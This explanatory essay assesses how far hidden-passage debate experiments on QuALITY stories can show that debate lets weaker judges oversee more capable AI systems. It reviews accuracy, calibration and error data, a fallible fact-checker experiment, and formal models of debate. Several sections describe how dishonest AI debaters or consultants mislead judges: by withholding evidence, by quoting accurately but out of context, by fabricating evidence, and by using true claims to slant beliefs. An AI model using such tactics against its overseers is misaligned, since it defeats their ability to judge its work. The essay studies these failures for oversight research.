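# How hidden-passage reading tasks differ from overseeing superhuman AI

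## How the hidden-passage experiments work and what they found

Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker overseer can reliably judge the work of a more capable AI system. Developers need it because of how they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they rate highly. This works while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. When they can't, training rewards answers that sound right. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on work at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, Sam Bowman gives the example of a model that proposes candidate drug molecules for a new disease. The model may have drawn together more of the literature than any person could, but its proposal is close to useless if nobody knows whether to trust it.

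*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, describes one proposed method, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. Each debater is rewarded for convincing the judge. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, an opponent can easily refute a false claim, and a model trained to win learns to avoid making one. Whether this holds for real judges, with ordinary attention spans and blind spots, has to be tested.

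An experiment on overseeing superhuman AI needs experts who know more than the judge, and researchers who know which expert was right. If a question is beyond human ability, nobody can score the judge's answer. Most of these experiments therefore use reading-comprehension questions, and let the debaters read the source text but keep it from the judge. A question posed this way is called a hidden-passage task. A student who has spent forty minutes with a story stands in for a superhuman AI, and the researchers score the judge's answers against the answer key.

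The questions usually come from QuALITY ("Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!"), a multiple-choice dataset that Richard Pang and colleagues published in 2022. The debate experiments use its public-domain science-fiction stories because a judge can't work out an invented plot from general knowledge. The stories are typically six or seven thousand tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The experiments use only the harder questions, which most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story. The researchers keep two of the four listed answers, the correct one and the wrong one that earlier readers had marked as the best decoy.

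A judge's score after a debate means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline is an unaided judge, who sees the question and the two answers but gets no help from an expert. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced a more demanding one, consultancy, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The judge questions a single expert, who is randomly assigned an answer to argue for and so argues for the wrong one half the time. The researchers intended consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which one person faces one unreliable expert and nobody else is there to object.

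Consultancy may be too weak a baseline when a coin flip decides which answer the expert argues for. An AI system wouldn't normally choose its answer that way, so the comparison could make debate look better than it is. Later work drops the coin flip. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) compares debate with open consultancy, in which the expert argues for the answer it would itself give. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses open consultancy as the baseline for proposer-critic debate, in which one model writes an answer and another says whether it agrees and why, so neither has to defend a claim it would reject. But the two experiments that established the hidden-passage results both used the coin flip.

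### One session from start to finish

Michael and colleagues ran their sessions between February and August 2023 with 19 people at New York University, twelve of them undergraduates from the debate team. The transcripts they published, which they call "cherry-picked", include several sessions on one question, so readers can compare debate and consultancy on the same material.

The story is *The Cool War*. Pashkov, a Russian spy, travels to Stockholm to change places with an American colonel, and while there he sells arms to two Cuban agents. The question is why he sells them the arms. Answer A is that he wanted to use the Cubans as a scapegoat for his own plans. Answer B is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

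The judge begins by giving a probability for each answer, here 50% each. Both debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's, then take turns speaking. Each turn allows 750 characters, of which up to 250 may be verified quotes, which software has confirmed match the hidden text word for word. The judge sees these highlighted in yellow. Debater A opens with the arrest of the two Cubans, the discovery of a cache of arms, and the Cubans' complaint that they were "framed by a fat little Russian". Debater B quotes Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." B's quote appears to answer the question. The judge moves to 70% for B, asks A whether the fat little Russian is Pashkov, and asks B to quote the whole exchange.

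A replies with a line in which Pashkov gives his size for a hospital gown as "short and fat". B argues that Russians and Cubans were allies in the Cold War and quotes some friendly talk from the end of the sale. The judge shifts to 60% for A but can't see how buying arms led to the arrest. A then quotes the decisive sentence, in which Pashkov drops an invoice he stole from the Cubans onto the front seat of a stolen car. In a second quote, a captain reports finding the car and the invoice. B is still trying to fit the sale scene within the quote limit and contests none of this. The judge notes that all of A's evidence comes later in the story than B's, goes to 99% for A, who is correct, and stops.

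Stopping is a decision with a price on it. The judge's score is

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The logarithm makes this a strictly proper scoring rule: a judge maximises the expected score only by reporting what he or she believes. The second term is there because debaters with unlimited turns could quote until the judge had the entire story, and the expertise gap would be gone. Debaters receive log₂ of the probability that the judge gives to their own side. They pay no length penalty, since otherwise a debater who expected to lose would have a reason to lose quickly.

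In the consultancy session on the same question, the consultant was assigned answer B. Over eleven speeches, this judge asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, refused to accept any more unverified quotes, and asked what a dishonest debater would cite in favour of A. The consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest, called A a tough sell, and returned to the line about disturbance near the United States, but never quoted the sentence about the invoice in the stolen car. The judge suspected that the consultant might be hiding something but still ended at 60% for B, the wrong answer. The penalty was 1.32 points for the forecast and roughly another half point for length, compared with a forecast penalty of about 0.01 in the debate.

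### Accuracy

Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions, all with human judges. Human experts took part in 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and GPT-4 played the expert in another 87 debates and 76 consultancies. With human experts, judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). With GPT-4, they chose correctly in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is no detectable difference. The team estimates the highest achievable accuracy at 92.5%, because the debaters thought some questions were arguable or wrongly marked. Alicia Parrish and colleagues had earlier found no benefit from one- and two-turn debates on QuALITY.

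The ten-point gap is only just statistically significant. The team devised the consultancy arm in June 2023, after four months of debates, and the pool of participants had changed by then. The difference between the two conditions is still significant in a model that adjusts for differences between judges (p = 0.0487).

The GPT-4 result arose because the model was bad at debating and even worse at deceiving judges. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round as the human experts did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for people. When it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge in 40% of cases.

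Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, applied the method to language models, using copies of GPT-4-Turbo with access to the story as debaters. For each turn, the system drafted sixteen arguments, and a model that couldn't see the story picked the one it rated most persuasive. Debates ran for three rounds, and each transcript was limited to 900 words, whether it held one expert or two. The judges were language models or people. For the main human test, the team trained 30 annotators, kept 21, and gathered 953 judgements on 47 questions.

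| Study | Experts | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Unaided judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | people | people | 84% | 74% | not run |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | people | 78% | 80% | not run |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | people | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | language models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Human judges did better with debate than with consultancy, both when they only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the experts during the session (p = 0.048). The advantage has now appeared twice, with different debaters and judges, and the second time the debaters were AIs. A consultant helped the model judges very little, since their accuracy was 54%, close to chance.

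Khan and colleagues also express the benefit as a share of what was there to gain:

performance gap recovered = (accuracy with the procedure − unaided accuracy) / (accuracy with the text − unaided accuracy)

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%. Without the story, judges scored 48% unaided and 75.6% with debate. Debate therefore closed about 62% of the gap between judging without the story and judging with it, in line with the reported 60%.

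The team measured the unaided figure for people after the main test, in a separate run on 24 other questions, so the 28-point gain for human judges compares different sets of questions. A gain that large is unlikely to vanish on a matched set, but its exact size is less reliable. Michael and colleagues did not test unaided judges. Their judges began almost every session close to even odds, so the natural comparison is with chance, at 50%.

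### Confidence

For oversight, whether judges know when they are unsure matters almost as much as whether they are right. Bowman describes the aim as precision over recall, meaning that many debates may end undecided as long as the confident verdicts are correct. If a judge is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence, for example, are correct. Michael and colleagues measure miscalibration by expected calibration error. They sort judgements into confidence bands ten points wide, compare stated confidence with accuracy in each band, and average the differences, so a lower score is better. Judges' final verdicts scored 0.11 in human debates and 0.17 in human consultancies. With GPT-4 as the expert, they scored 0.16 in debates and 0.17 in consultancies.

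Judges in every condition were overconfident when they reported more than 90% confidence. In human debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time, barely above the average for all debates. Bowman reports that judges confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions, even after months of practice and regular feedback. He adds in his slides that there may not be many easy gains in accuracy left on QuALITY.

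The judges' scores reflect penalties for long sessions and confident mistakes. A judge who stopped at once with 50–50 would have scored −1. Human debate averaged −0.89. The other three conditions all averaged below −1, with human consultancy lowest at −1.24, so their judges would have scored better on average by stopping at once with 50–50, even though one of these conditions had 74% accuracy.

Khan and colleagues found better calibration among their human judges, who were, if anything, underconfident in debates. Excluding verdicts on finished debate transcripts given with less than 75% confidence leaves 65% of the questions, with 94% accuracy on them. Debate did better than consultancy at every such cut-off. However, the interface capped stated confidence at 95%, which removes part of the range where the New York judges went wrong. The language-model judges, reading the same transcripts,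 were overconfident under every procedure.

### Where the judges went wrong

Both teams reviewed the sessions that judges got wrong and tagged the causes, allowing several per session. In the consultancies of Michael and colleagues, the most common cause, in 52% of errors, was that the judge could not extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. *The Cool War* is an example. In their debates, the most common cause, at 46%, was that the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story. Inattentive judges contributed to 38% of debate errors, and in a third of them the judge stopped too soon, after a single round or immediately after changing sides.

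Khan and colleagues found that the same two failures were the most common, by wider margins. Judges in their study got 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates wrong. Unextracted evidence was a factor in 74% of the consultancy errors, and the correct debater's poor choice of quotes was a factor in 67% of the debate errors. The consultancy problem is hard to fix, they explain, because a judge who asks for contrary evidence and gets none cannot tell an honest consultant with nothing to show from a dishonest one who is hiding something. An opponent who has read the same story can resolve that uncertainty by producing the missing passage.

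Michael and colleagues use their error counts to argue that debate's advantage over consultancy should grow as AI systems get stronger. They expect honest debaters to make fewer mistakes as they improve, and consultants to become more effective at concealment. This forecast rests on little data. Given their accuracy figures, the percentages describe about 24 lost debates and 25 lost consultancies, so "46%" is about eleven sessions. They also concede that better debaters would be better at arguing for the wrong answer.

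In both studies, judges seldom erred because the arguments were hard to follow. Michael and colleagues attributed 4% of debate errors to a confusing debate. Khan and colleagues attributed 9% to a confusing debate and 2% to an invalid leap of logic by the judge. Far more often, the judge never saw the right passage or overlooked it. These failures of search and attention give little idea of how a judge would do against an expert who reasons better than the judge does.

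### Five findings

Taken together, the two studies support five claims, some of them much better than others:

1. Debate beats the unaided judge. Only Khan and colleagues measured this directly, and the gain was 28 points for both kinds of judge.
2. Debate beats consultancy, by ten points for human judges in each study when the debaters were competent.
3. Accuracy rises with the skill of the debaters. In the New York data it went from 78% with GPT-4 to 84% with people, a step too small to be statistically significant; Khan and colleagues saw it climb as they made model debaters more persuasive.
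4. Human judges are better calibrated after a debate than after a consultancy.
5. A small part of the text suffices: human debaters revealed 3.5% of the story on average.

### From the findings to real oversight

Nobody runs these experiments out of an interest in Pashkov. The argument that connects them with superhuman AI has four premises:

1. On hidden-passage questions, judges who read a debate choose correctly more often than judges who work alone or with a consultant.
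2. They do so because debaters with opposed interests expose each other's false claims.
3. An expert who has read a text that the judge has not read is a fair stand-in for an AI system more capable than its overseer.
4. The experts who argued for wrong answers misled the judge about as skilfully as such a system could.

If all four hold, judges should also choose correctly more often when superhuman systems debate in front of them.

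The accuracy results support the claim that judges do better with debate, but researchers disagree about why. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which still uses QuALITY with the text hidden, defends the set-up by arguing that a judge without the text must decide solely by the quality of the arguments, so the outcome reflects reasoning skill. Elasky and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson. Because debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage, they suggest that some of the gain comes from retrieving evidence rather than from better verification. The error counts favour their reading, and so does the wider record. Summarising that record in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report that debate outperforms consultancy when there is a hidden source text, but does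 not consistently beat having the judge answer directly when there is none.

Retrieval can't fully explain debate's advantage, however, because consultants have read the passage too. In the New York sessions, human consultants quoted slightly more new text per round than the two debaters together (402 characters against 362), but judges still did worse with consultants. Having an opponent therefore helped in some way beyond the amount of text quoted. Debaters may have chosen more useful quotes, or judges may have benefited from knowing that an opponent who had read the passage had left a claim unchallenged.

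Both teams acknowledge a limit to how well their experts stand in for superhuman AI. Khan and colleagues note that their strong and weak parties differ only in access to information; in some of their runs, GPT-4-Turbo judged a debate between two copies of GPT-4-Turbo. The expert there has an information gap over the judge, meaning it has material the judge has not seen. A superhuman system would presumably also have a reasoning gap, an advantage that remains when both have the same material. Michael and colleagues defend hiding the text as closer to judging "systems which are much more knowledgeable than oneself" than the earlier practice of letting judges skim it. That seems right for knowledge, but they don't claim the same for skill in reasoning or persuasion.

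The premise about dishonest experts is the hardest to test. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) objects that debate experiments measure only simulated misalignment, since they depend on present models arguing falsely when told to. Khan and colleagues add that models trained with RLHF lean towards honesty, and the human debaters in New York may have missed the best dishonest strategies.

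A difference between a hidden-passage task and real oversight matters only if it involves a feature that helped to cause the experimental result and is absent from the real case. Every experiment differs from its target in many ways, so a list of differences proves little. For example, some real overseers may be unable to question the experts as a judge can, but Khan and colleagues found identical human accuracy in debates with and without questions, so this should make little difference. The presence of an equally skilled opponent probably did help to cause the result, but a developer can provide one in the real case by running two copies of the same model.

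It is usually easy to see that a feature of these experiments is absent from the real case. Showing that the feature helped cause a result requires an experiment that removes it or, if that isn't possible, a close reading of transcripts. A feature can also contribute to one finding but not another. For example, hiding the passage nearly guarantees that debate beats the unaided judge, because a judge who knows nothing about the passage can gain from any honest quote. It gives no such guarantee that debate will beat a consultant who has read the same passage.

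Four features of the hidden-passage task are serious candidates on both counts. A fixed text settles disputes, because both sides must accept it and software can check any quotation against it. Each question has one correct answer, recorded in the answer key and agreed on by earlier readers. The decisive evidence is short enough to quote in a turn or two. The experts have read everything relevant to the answer. Bowman's question about drug molecules has none of these features. The literature contradicts itself, several molecules or none might work, the case for any one of them may rest on hundreds of results, and neither debater knows the result of the trial because nobody has run it yet.

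## A fixed text that both sides must accept

In a hidden-passage task, both debaters argue from the same story, which doesn't change and which both can read in full. No other document bears on the question. The story is also true by stipulation, because the question is about the world its author invented. A debater may argue that a character is lying, but not that the story is wrong about what the character did.

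A text that both debaters must accept settles most disputes of fact. If one debater claims that Pashkov left a stolen invoice in a car and the other denies it, a sentence in *The Cool War* shows who is right. The first assumption of debate listed in *The limits of AI safety via debate*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, is that a claim too hard for the judge must break down into parts the judge can verify in a reasonable time. The essay gives the example of a person from 1800 who hears about the video game Fortnite and would find it nearly impossible to verify anything about computers or the internet. A shared story nearly guarantees that the assumption holds, because the parts are sentences that software can look up.

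Completeness is the least certain of the four properties, because writers leave things unsaid. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every untimed reader had called answerable and unambiguous. Even so, in 14% of the debates their judges decided wrongly, the correct answer required large inferences or guesses beyond the text.

### What a verified quote guarantees

In the system that Khan and colleagues built, a debater puts tags around any passage it wants to quote. Software removes punctuation and capitalization from both the passage and the story, then looks for an exact match. The judge sees the passage marked as verified if there is a match and as unverified if there isn't. The software ignores untagged quotations. Khan and colleagues instruct the judge to trust only verified quotes, and the debaters to point out when an opponent offers none.

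Human judges relied heavily on these marks. In a survey that 16 of the 21 annotators completed, 81% said they decided mostly based on quotes. Model judges used the marks less consistently and sometimes accepted unverified quotes despite the instruction.

A match guarantees that the quoted words occur in the story in that order. Because the software ignores punctuation, a question quoted as a statement would still pass. A match does not show that the words are relevant to the question being debated, that they mean the same thing in context, or that the debater has interpreted them correctly.

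The debate over *The Cool War* shows the difference. Debater B accurately quoted Pashkov's line about "any disturbance close to the United States", but the quote moved the judge towards the wrong answer. Debater A's later quotes revealed that Pashkov was speaking to men he was about to frame.

Researchers like QuALITY partly because models can mislead with accurate quotes from its stories. Khan and colleagues recommend it because a long story contains many passages that make the best wrong answer look right. When told to defend a falsehood, models trained to be honest often conceded on other datasets, but on QuALITY they could build a case from real quotations.

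### Debates without quotes

Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotes contributed by running debates and consultancies in which experts could submit only quotes, only arguments, or both, as in the main experiment. GPT-4-Turbo served as expert and judge. In both debate and consultancy, judges were least accurate when they saw only arguments. The team's explanation is that an expert with the wrong answer can lie more easily without quotes. Judges who saw only quotes were the most accurate, well ahead of those who saw quotes and arguments together.

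The second, more surprising result is that adding the experts' words to the quotes made the judge less accurate, because those words helped the side that was wrong. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* defends hidden passages on the grounds that a judge without the text has to decide by the quality of the arguments. The result is a problem for that defence, since the model judges in this test did better with no arguments.

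The version with arguments alone removed both the quoted evidence and the software check, so the comparison can't show how much of the loss came from each. Letting experts quote freely with no check would separate the two effects. Quotes also helped in both consultancy and debate, so their usefulness alone doesn't explain why debate did better.

Khan and colleagues limit their results to settings where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without it, they argue, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to tell that it was invented.

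Other work suggests that models are vulnerable to this kind of invention. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) tested seven language models with fabricated evidence for false claims, refined until it looked plausible and coherent. Such evidence can include made-up expert statements and supposedly leaked reports. On average, the models' belief scores for the false claims rose by 93.0%. A quote check blocks the simplest version of this trick, because a made-up passage never receives the verified mark. Without a check, the opponent could still call the evidence fake, but the judge would have to decide which debater to believe.

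### Sources that can be wrong

The work that developers want to oversee seldom comes with a text like this. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) gives the example of asking an AI system for a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation. Debaters could quote published studies to support the report, and software could check each quotation against the original. A match would prove that the study contains the sentence, but the sentence could still be false.

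Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a drug reduces deaths. One accurately quotes a trial that found a reduction, and the other accurately quotes a trial that found none. The judge has to decide which trial was better designed, whether either had enough patients, and whether the patients resembled the people who will take the drug. But the judge needed experts to answer those questions in the first place. Using the raw data instead of the papers doesn't solve the problem, because the debaters can accept every number in a table and still disagree about whether the drug caused the difference between two groups.

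Research also lacks the story's other properties, since some results are never published and new trials can overturn old ones. Khan and colleagues add that a stronger model may have "parametric knowledge", which it absorbed in training and can't easily trace to any source. If much of a superhuman system's advantage comes from such knowledge, neither side will have a passage to quote.

Sometimes the evidence doesn't exist yet. Debaters may be able to agree on an experiment that would settle their dispute, and if the judge can run it easily, the result can be as decisive as the text is in a dispute about a story. A test of whether a machine produces more energy than it consumes might work this way. But a drug trial takes years, and the judge may have to decide now whether the drug is worth testing.

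Khan and colleagues propose grounding debates in whatever evidence a field can verify, such as quotations from trusted sources, simulators for mathematics, and experimental data for physics. This seems right but incomplete. In the hidden-passage task, the experimenters stipulated that the source was trustworthy, but in medicine or public policy somebody has to work out which sources deserve trust, and that often requires settling the question under debate.

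### Domains with an exact check

Some domains do have an external check, and it can be stronger than a quote check because it tests the claim itself rather than only the wording of the evidence. A programmer can run code against tests. A proof assistant, software that verifies each step of a formal proof, can establish that a theorem follows from its assumptions. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, for example, includes debates on code and logic problems.

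A check may also take far less computation than the work it verifies. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, mention a classic test of the claim that AB = C, where A and B are large matrices. The verifier picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which avoids multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the two results agree at most half the time, so a wrong product passes ten independent tests less than once in a thousand attempts.

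An exact check can only be applied to something exact. As Zhang and colleagues note, a formal theorem may not match the informal claim somebody wanted to prove. Tests cover only the behaviour their author thought to test. A person must still judge whether the theorem or the tests capture the original question, much as a debate judge must decide what a verified quote has to do with the answer.

### Checks that are sometimes wrong

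Most real checks lie somewhere between a string match and nothing. Take a fact-checker that confirms 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. By Bayes' rule, a confirmation multiplies the odds that a claim is true by

0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5

After a confirmation, a judge who began at even odds should move to 82%. A failure to confirm multiplies the odds by 0.10 / 0.80, or one eighth, so the same judge should move to 11%. An exact quote check never passes a false quotation, so after a single pass the judge can be certain of the wording, whatever the starting odds.

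The gap widens when a debater can choose what to submit. Khan and colleagues ran the quote check on all sixteen drafts of each argument before choosing the most persuasive. Choosing among drafts is harmless with an exact check, because no number of attempts gets a false quotation through. But if the fallible checker's errors were independent, a debater that tried sixteen separate false claims would have a 97% chance of getting at least one confirmed. A judge who saw only the confirmed claim and applied the factor of 4.5 would be badly misled.

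Another problem is that checking one step reveals little about a long argument. Suppose that an argument has ten steps, that a bad argument has one false step, and that the judge checks a step at random. The check confirms the step 90% of the time in a sound argument and 83% of the time in a bad one, since nine of the bad argument's ten steps are true. A confirmation therefore multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by only 1.08. If an opponent points to the suspect step, a confirmation again multiplies the odds by 4.5. A fallible check is therefore more useful with an honest opponent than alone, provided that the opponent can find the error.

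Zhang and colleagues develop a general theory of such reviews, where a person questions a single AI system and may make mistakes checking its answers. The reviewer accepts a claim after enough passed checks and rejects it at the first failure. Each extra check lets fewer false claims through but also rejects more true ones. Suppose the checks are independent and, when a claim is false, always test something false. With the 90% and 20% figures, a reviewer who requires one pass accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A reviewer who requires five passes accepts 59% of true claims and 0.03% of false ones.

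The theory limits the chance of accepting a false claim, however the AI system behaves, only if somebody can first supply a limit on how often each check passes something false. A conference schedule shows where such a limit can come from. If a schedule must meet J requirements and breaks at least one, checking a random requirement against fixed records exposes the fault with probability at least 1/J. The chance of a false pass is zero for quotations from a story, but it is hard to see how anyone would calculate it for a claim that rests on a contested literature. Human checkers can't easily solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument, and the judges' assessments varied so much that the combined verdict was unreliable.

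### An experiment with a fallible fact-checker

A small experiment from 2026 kept the hidden text but replaced the exact check with a fallible one. The experimenter used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-length descriptions of three fictional worlds, including their politics and history. The model also wrote 106 questions about these worlds, each of which required the reader to combine several facts. One asked whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one state's economy relative to its rival's.

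Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, debated each question for three rounds with access to the description. The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. It couldn't read the description, but it could send a limited number of queries to a fact-checker, another copy of the 70B model that had the description. Each query asked whether the description supported an assertion from the debate, and the fact-checker answered yes, no or "not addressed". Each main condition had 318 debates, three per question. The table shows the share that the dishonest debater won.

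| Queries allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates) | not run |

Both judges made more errors with a few queries. The 70B judge's errors rose from about 6 debates in 318 to 28 with one query and 30 with two, too large an increase to attribute to chance. The smaller judge's increase with one query could easily be noise. The perfect score with twenty queries is weak evidence of recovery, because a judge that still erred 5.3% of the time would get 39 debates in a row right about one time in eight.

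The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without queries and wrongly with them, and found two main causes. About 60% of the 70B judge's new errors began with a mistake by the fact-checker. The judge asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the fact-checker answered no. In one case the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but didn't mention any dispute, so the fact-checker should have answered "not addressed". It answered no, and the honest debater lost credit for a mostly correct claim.

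The other cause accounted for about 80% of the smaller judge's new errors. The judge asked whether a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater was correct, was correctly told yes, and concluded that this debater had the better case. That confirmation was equally likely whichever answer was right, so in the earlier calculation it should multiply the odds by 1, but the judge treated it as evidence. Neither a better fact-checker nor an exact quote check would have helped, because both would also confirm irrelevant truths.

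The experimenter doubts that the results reveal a deep weakness in debate. The first cause looks like a flaw in the design of the fact-checker, and the second was already much less common in the stronger judge. But people also misread fact-checks and give too much weight to accurate but irrelevant facts, so greater capability may not remove the problem. Another reason for caution about the size of the effect is that the 70B judge was right 98% of the time before it asked anything, and a checker less reliable than that will do harm unless the judge gives its answers little weight.

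That 98% accuracy counts against the claim that debate needs verified evidence. These judges had no quote check and no queries, and the dishonest debaters could invent anything. But in the debate about the blockade, the dishonest side mostly didn't invent evidence. It granted that iron output had overtaken bronze and that the rival had lost toll revenue, then argued that neither mattered much. This is only one transcript, but it suggests that a shared text may restrain debaters even when nobody checks their quotes, at least if they are present-day models that lean towards honesty. The experiment also had no unaided judge for comparison, so some of the accuracy may have come from the wording of the answers. The result shows that a judge can do well against these debaters without a quote check, but not that a judge would do well against a determined liar.

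### True evidence and correct verdicts

A debater still has some freedom even when the check is exact and the verdict is correct. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out that a debater can usually win in several honest ways, so it can choose which true claims to present, in what order, and how to frame them. It can use that choice to influence what the judge believes about something else.

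They show this in a mathematical model of debate. One debater reports a probability at each step of a long computation, and the other may challenge any report. The verifier checks a challenged report by sampling and rejects it only if it is off by more than a set tolerance. The first debater can therefore shift every report slightly and still win. If the shifts depend on the answer to an unrelated question, each report reveals a little about that answer, and the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

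The debater in the model wins with the correct answer, so this result gives no reason to expect more wrong verdicts. Hidden-passage experiments would miss the side effect it describes, because they score only the judge's answer to the question posed. A reader of a policy report has more at stake than one answer. An AI system could defend a sound recommendation with accurate quotations chosen to also give the reader a slanted view of a rival policy. Holland and colleagues propose testing for small deviations that persist across many rounds, which limits the debater's freedom in their model but gives the verifier more work. Their test also needs a correct value to measure each deviation against, and there is no such value for a selection of true quotations.

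## Decisive evidence short enough to quote

In a typical hidden-passage debate, a few excerpts from the story are enough for a competent judge to reach the right answer. Once the judge in the debate over *The Cool War* had read the sentence about the stolen invoice and knew whose invoice it was, they needed little else from the story.

Michael and colleagues measured how much of each story their judges saw. The stories averaged 27,700 characters. Human debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average, or about 970 characters, roughly one long paragraph. Human consultancies revealed 5.8%, or about 1,600. Debate judges saw 61% as much text as consultancy judges but chose correctly more often. The team's explanation is that a lone consultant has to keep quoting to be believed, while a debater's claim gains some credibility when the opponent fails to refute it.

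The rules partly explain the low figure. If two debaters each quote the full 250 characters allowed per round, they reveal 1.8% of an average story. Human debates averaged 2.7 rounds, so even full use of the limit would have revealed only about 4.9%. The judges' choice to stop there is more informative, because another round would have had little downside for them and they were still usually right.

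The team had also tried to exclude questions that were too easy to settle by quotation. They kept only those that QuALITY's untimed readers had marked as needing more than one or two sentences of context. The readers' four options were a sentence or two, at least a long paragraph or two, at least a third of the passage, and most or all of it. The dataset's paper, *QuALITY* (2021), reports that 81.3% of the hard questions needed at least a long paragraph or two, compared with 73.9% of the easy ones, so the filter would remove just under a fifth of the hard questions.

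This makes the 3.5% figure more impressive, but the two facts are compatible. The readers rated how much text a person needs to answer alone. A debater who knows the story can quote the two or three sentences that matter and summarise the surrounding scene, and the opponent can object if the summary is false. The filter removes questions that one quote would answer, but it leaves many whose evidence is in one or two scenes.

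Some claims about fiction are harder to support than that. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), a test of how well language models understand whole novels, asked annotators to sort claims by the evidence needed to check them. One or two consecutive sentences can settle some claims, and others need a passage of up to three or four paragraphs. For the rest, the reader has to piece together information scattered through the book. A claim that a narrator becomes less trustworthy as a novel goes on would probably belong in this last group. A debater could quote one suspicious remark, but the claim is about a pattern across hundreds of pages.

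### Claims with scattered support

Much of the work developers want to oversee involves claims of this kind. A claim that a treatment effect has shrunk over thirty years rests on all the studies from those years, and any single study is compatible with the opposite trend. A claim that a large program has no security flaw rests on every line of it, so no excerpt can prove the claim, though quoting one flawed line would refute it. A forecast may combine dozens of weak indicators, none of which would persuade anyone alone.

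Michael and colleagues list a related open problem, which they call debates about inductive knowledge. An expert may have learned a complex pattern from very many examples and be unable to express it briefly, or at all. They mention honed intuition, specialised know-how and knowledge of a language. For example, most English speakers know to say "big red ball" rather than "red big ball", but few could say why. Powerful AI systems may have a lot of useful knowledge like this, and debates about short stories don't show whether a judge could access it.

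### Ten features and three revelations

Kovařík and Carey's *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) uses a simple mathematical model to show why scattered support is a problem for short debates. In this model, called "feature debate", a long list of features describes the world completely. Both debaters know all the features and take turns revealing one at a time. They can't lie about a feature's value, because the judge could check. The judge starts with correct odds for every feature and updates them correctly after each revelation, but has patience for only a limited number of revelations.

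Suppose a claim is true only if all of K features hold, and the judge gives even odds on each. After r of them have turned out to hold, the judge's probability for the claim is

P = (1/2)^(K − r)

With K = 10 and three features shown, seven remain, and the judge's probability that the claim is true is 1/128, even if the claim is true and every feature shown so far supports it. After nine features, the probability is still only 1/2. The opposing debater can win without saying anything false by using every turn on irrelevant features.

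A false claim of the same form is much easier to settle. If the sixth feature fails, the opponent reveals it and the probability drops to zero. Likewise, if any one of the ten features would be enough to make a claim true, its defender needs to reveal only one that holds. Questions about why Pashkov sold the arms are closer to these easy cases, because one scene can settle them.

Kovařík and Carey prove that the honest debater can always win if it has at least as many turns as there are relevant features, since it can reveal them all without help. With one turn too few, the error can be as large as possible. They also describe how a dishonest debater can waste the honest debater's turns by revealing a feature that looks like a serious problem. The honest debater then has to spend one or more turns showing that something else cancels it out.

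Their model also covers evidence that accumulates gradually. If the pieces of evidence are independent, the judge can multiply the odds by the strength of each piece, and both debaters do best by presenting their strongest pieces first. Suppose that thirty studies each favour the true answer by 1.5 to 1, while three others each favour the wrong answer by 4 to 1. A judge who started at even odds and read all thirty-three would favour the true answer by about 3,000 to 1. If each debater could present only three studies, the same judge would give the true answer a 5% chance. All six studies would pass a quote check, because neither debater misquoted anything.

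### Asking the opponent to name the false part

Debaters in the feature-debate model can reveal individual features but, unlike real debaters, can't make a summary claim such as "all ten features hold". Kovařík and Carey acknowledge this, and think such high-level claims are probably critical to the success of debate. In the ten-feature problem, allowing them reduces the number of revelations needed from ten to at most one. The honest debater asserts that all ten features hold and challenges the opponent to name one that doesn't. If the opponent names the sixth, the judge checks the sixth. If the opponent names none, the judge can treat that as a concession.

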